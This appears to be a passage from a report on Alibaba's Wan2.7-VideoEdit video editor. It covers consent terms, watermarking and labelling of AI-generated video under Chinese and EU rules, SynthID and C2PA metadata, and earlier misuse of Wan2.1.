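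The screening may also be stricter for some customers than for others. Qwen Cloud's customer agreement (2026) makes customers responsible for the consequences if they ask to change the threshold at which its system detects violations. The agreement does not specify who qualifies for a change or how far the threshold can move.

### What the terms require about consent

Qwen Cloud's agreement, updated on 27 August 2026, covers the material customers submit and the videos they receive. Customers guarantee that they have "the necessary consents from relevant individuals or third parties". They must not impersonate anyone, violate privacy or publicity rights, or use the models to fabricate or spread false information. Qwen Cloud can suspend customers who break these rules and report them to the authorities.

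This arrangement is weak because it relies on the customer's promise. The person in the clip is not a party to the agreement, and its general terms bar outsiders from enforcing it under Singapore's law on third-party contract rights. That person would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or defamation, or persuade Alibaba to act.

Alibaba has a more specific rule for copying voices in free trials on its Chinese developer platform. Under Alibaba Cloud's service-specific terms, people who try features such as voice cloning must upload recordings of their own voice, and may not use the voice of another person or a child. Trial users may use the results only to evaluate a model, and may not publish them. In the dialogue example for Wan2.7-VideoEdit, however, the voices come from whoever is in the source clip. The terms do not make clear whether the voice-cloning rule also covers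 such an edit during a trial.

Consumers who use the Qwen app must follow a separate Alibaba usage policy, in force since 13 December 2025. It forbids intimate images made without the person's consent and the use of personal or biometric data without lawful consent. It also warns against asking for a song in a named person's voice. Users can report violations in the app, and Alibaba can suspend the accounts responsible. These rules are more explicit about images of people than the developers' agreement, but they too depend largely on users' honesty and on someone noticing a violation.

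### Visible and hidden marks

Customers can have Alibaba put the words "AI-generated" in the lower-right corner of the video. The mark is off by default in the API, according to Alibaba Cloud's current Chinese reference and Qwen Cloud's editing guide. Alibaba's sample requests turn it on, so developers who copy them will get the mark. The API default does not determine whether videos made in the Qwen app or on the Wan website carry the mark, because Alibaba can choose the setting for users there.

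A video can also carry a hidden mark, either as metadata stored in the file or as an invisible watermark, a pattern in the picture or sound that software can detect. The API references for Wan2.7-VideoEdit mention neither.

Indirect evidence suggests that Alibaba could be adding an identifying mark to Wan2.7's videos. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes a system that detects AI-generated content, adds digital watermarks and checks that labels comply with Chinese rules. Alibaba says it refined the system in Qwen and other products, but does not name Wan2.7. But Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos* describes a separate tool that businesses can use to mark their videos, which suggests that customers may sometimes have to add the marks themselves.

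A customer could submit an edited clip to Alibaba's video-detection service. According to Alibaba Cloud, the service estimates whether a video is AI-generated, looks for a hidden identifier and returns any AI-related metadata it finds. A negative result would not prove that the footage is genuine.

The detection service may also be less suited to edited videos than to generated ones. Alibaba's image detector looks for partial AI editing, but the company describes its video detector only as judging whether a video is likely to be AI-generated. Alibaba gives no accuracy figures for real footage in which only a sentence or an object has changed.

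### Who must label a video in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a national standard that took effect the same day, sets out the technical details for both.

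The company that provides the AI service must add the labels. For video, the visible label goes on the opening frame and near the player, and the metadata must identify the content as synthetic and give the provider's name or code. Anyone who posts the video must declare that it is AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function. Platforms must check the metadata and inform viewers. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists a duty to preserve the labels.

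An exception for visible labels helps explain how Alibaba can offer videos without one. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. The exception does not cover the hidden label. It is less clear whether a customer who leaves Alibaba's default setting unchanged has made such a request.

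Qwen Cloud's agreement divides responsibility similarly. Customers must conspicuously label the output they publish if the applicable law requires it. A business that builds an editing app on Wan2.7-VideoEdit may have further duties because it provides an AI service to its own users. The Chinese measures probably do not apply to a customer who uses the model and publishes the result only outside China.

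### Who must label a video in the European Union

The EU's AI Act also gives the provider and the publisher separate duties. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-generated or manipulated. The law applies to companies outside the EU that offer their systems there. Qwen Cloud accepts customers in the European Economic Area, who sign their contracts with Alibaba's Dutch subsidiary, so the marking duty very probably covers Wan2.7-VideoEdit.

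The Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the material or its meaning. Making the light in a clip slightly warmer might qualify, but making a speaker say a new sentence almost certainly would not, even if most of the picture looked the same.

A person or organisation that uses an AI system to make a deepfake must disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A less intrusive notice is enough for obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works. The duty does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes a false clip of a neighbour as a private joke may be exempt, though other laws can still apply.

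The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The marking duty started the same day for new systems, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* uses that date in its commitment to mark new models' output from launch. Systems already on the market, such as Wan2.7-VideoEdit, have a later deadline. The European Commission proposed 2 February 2027, but in May 2026 the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 2 December 2026. If the final text kept that date, Alibaba must now mark the editor's output in the EU.

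| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Adds visible and hidden labels; may omit the visible one at a user's request | Adds a mark that software can read |
| Person who publishes | Declares AI content and uses the platform's label | Discloses deepfakes, except in purely personal use |
| Platform | Checks for labels and informs viewers | Has no labelling duty under Article 50 |

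### SynthID and the problem of reposting

Google's SynthID is better documented than any hidden mark in Wan2.7's output. It embeds an invisible watermark in the pixels of video frames. For text, it influences word choice to create a detectable pattern, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) describes. Google also built an online detector, but in November 2025 only approved journalists, media professionals and researchers could use it.

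OpenAI uses SynthID too, along with Content Credentials, which are metadata based on the open C2PA standard. Camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the same standard, so the metadata can document genuine recordings as well as AI-generated video. OpenAI warns that neither signal guarantees that content is accurate or unedited, so a clip with a valid record of its origin can still mislead viewers.

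Metadata can disappear when a social media platform converts an upload into a new file. A watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture, but compression can weaken it. Either mark helps ordinary viewers only if the platform checks for it and displays a notice.

Platforms often don't tell viewers that a video is AI-generated. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, including its Content Credentials, to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. One video is too few to estimate how often platforms label such videos, but the test illustrates why China's measures impose duties on platforms too.

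### Evidence of misuse

404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* documents misuse of Wan2.1, an older model. Within about 24 hours of its release in February 2025, hobbyists had used it to make and share dozens of pornographic videos. Members of a separate community that makes and shares intimate images of real people without their consent were already discussing its abilities.

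That case is weak evidence about Wan2.7-VideoEdit. It concerned video generation, not changes to recorded footage, and Alibaba had published Wan2.1 for anyone to download and modify. 404 Media reported that one user had already made an add-on for sexual content. People who run a model on their own computers don't have to go through Alibaba's screening. With Wan2.7-VideoEdit, every request goes through a company that can refuse it, keep records and close the user's account.

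Keeping the weights private limits misuse of this model but does not prevent people from falsifying video with other tools. Open editors such as VACE and Kiwi-Edit did much worse than Wan2.7 in *CoVEBench*, so for now anyone who uses one to avoid Alibaba's checks will usually get a much worse edit. That protection will weaken as open editors improve.
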